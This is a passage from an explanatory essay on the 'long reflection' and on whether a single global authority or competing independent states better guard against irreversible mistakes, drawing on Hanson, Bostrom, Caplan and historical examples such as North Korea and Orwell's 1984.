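During a long reflection, someone would have to stop impatient people from taking irreversible steps, such as seizing power or settling other star systems under their own rules. In his reply to MacAskill, Hanson worried that the central powers needed for this could themselves lock in humanity's values. If the reflection took a thousand years, those powers would also have to last far longer than premodern states did.

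The reflection could also go wrong. Whoever controlled information could steer people towards a conclusion, and agreement wouldn't prove the conclusion right. The authorities would also have a reason never to declare the reflection finished.

### Keeping rivals

Some critics think no design for a single authority can replace competition between independent ones. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too much on governance. Caplan argues that governments treat people better when they must compete for residents and capital, and that it is easier to see which policies work when countries try different ones. Bostrom acknowledges that a badly run state may lose its people to other countries, be invaded, or reform by copying a more successful neighbour. A bad singleton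 would face none of these pressures.

Rivals don't always correct a bad government, though. North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948 even though neighboring South Korea became far richer and freer. Rivalry also produces the arms races that a singleton is meant to prevent. Countries can learn from each other's economic mistakes because most countries survive them, but they couldn't learn from an engineered pandemic that killed everyone.

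Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. But they would survive only if the central government chose not to abolish them. Hitler's government abolished the parliaments of the German states within a year of taking power. Independent powers that agreed to ban only a few weapons would be harder to abolish, but they would correct one another's mistakes only if some of them stayed free. Caplan points out that in George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states share the world, and none of their elites can look abroad and see people living better.
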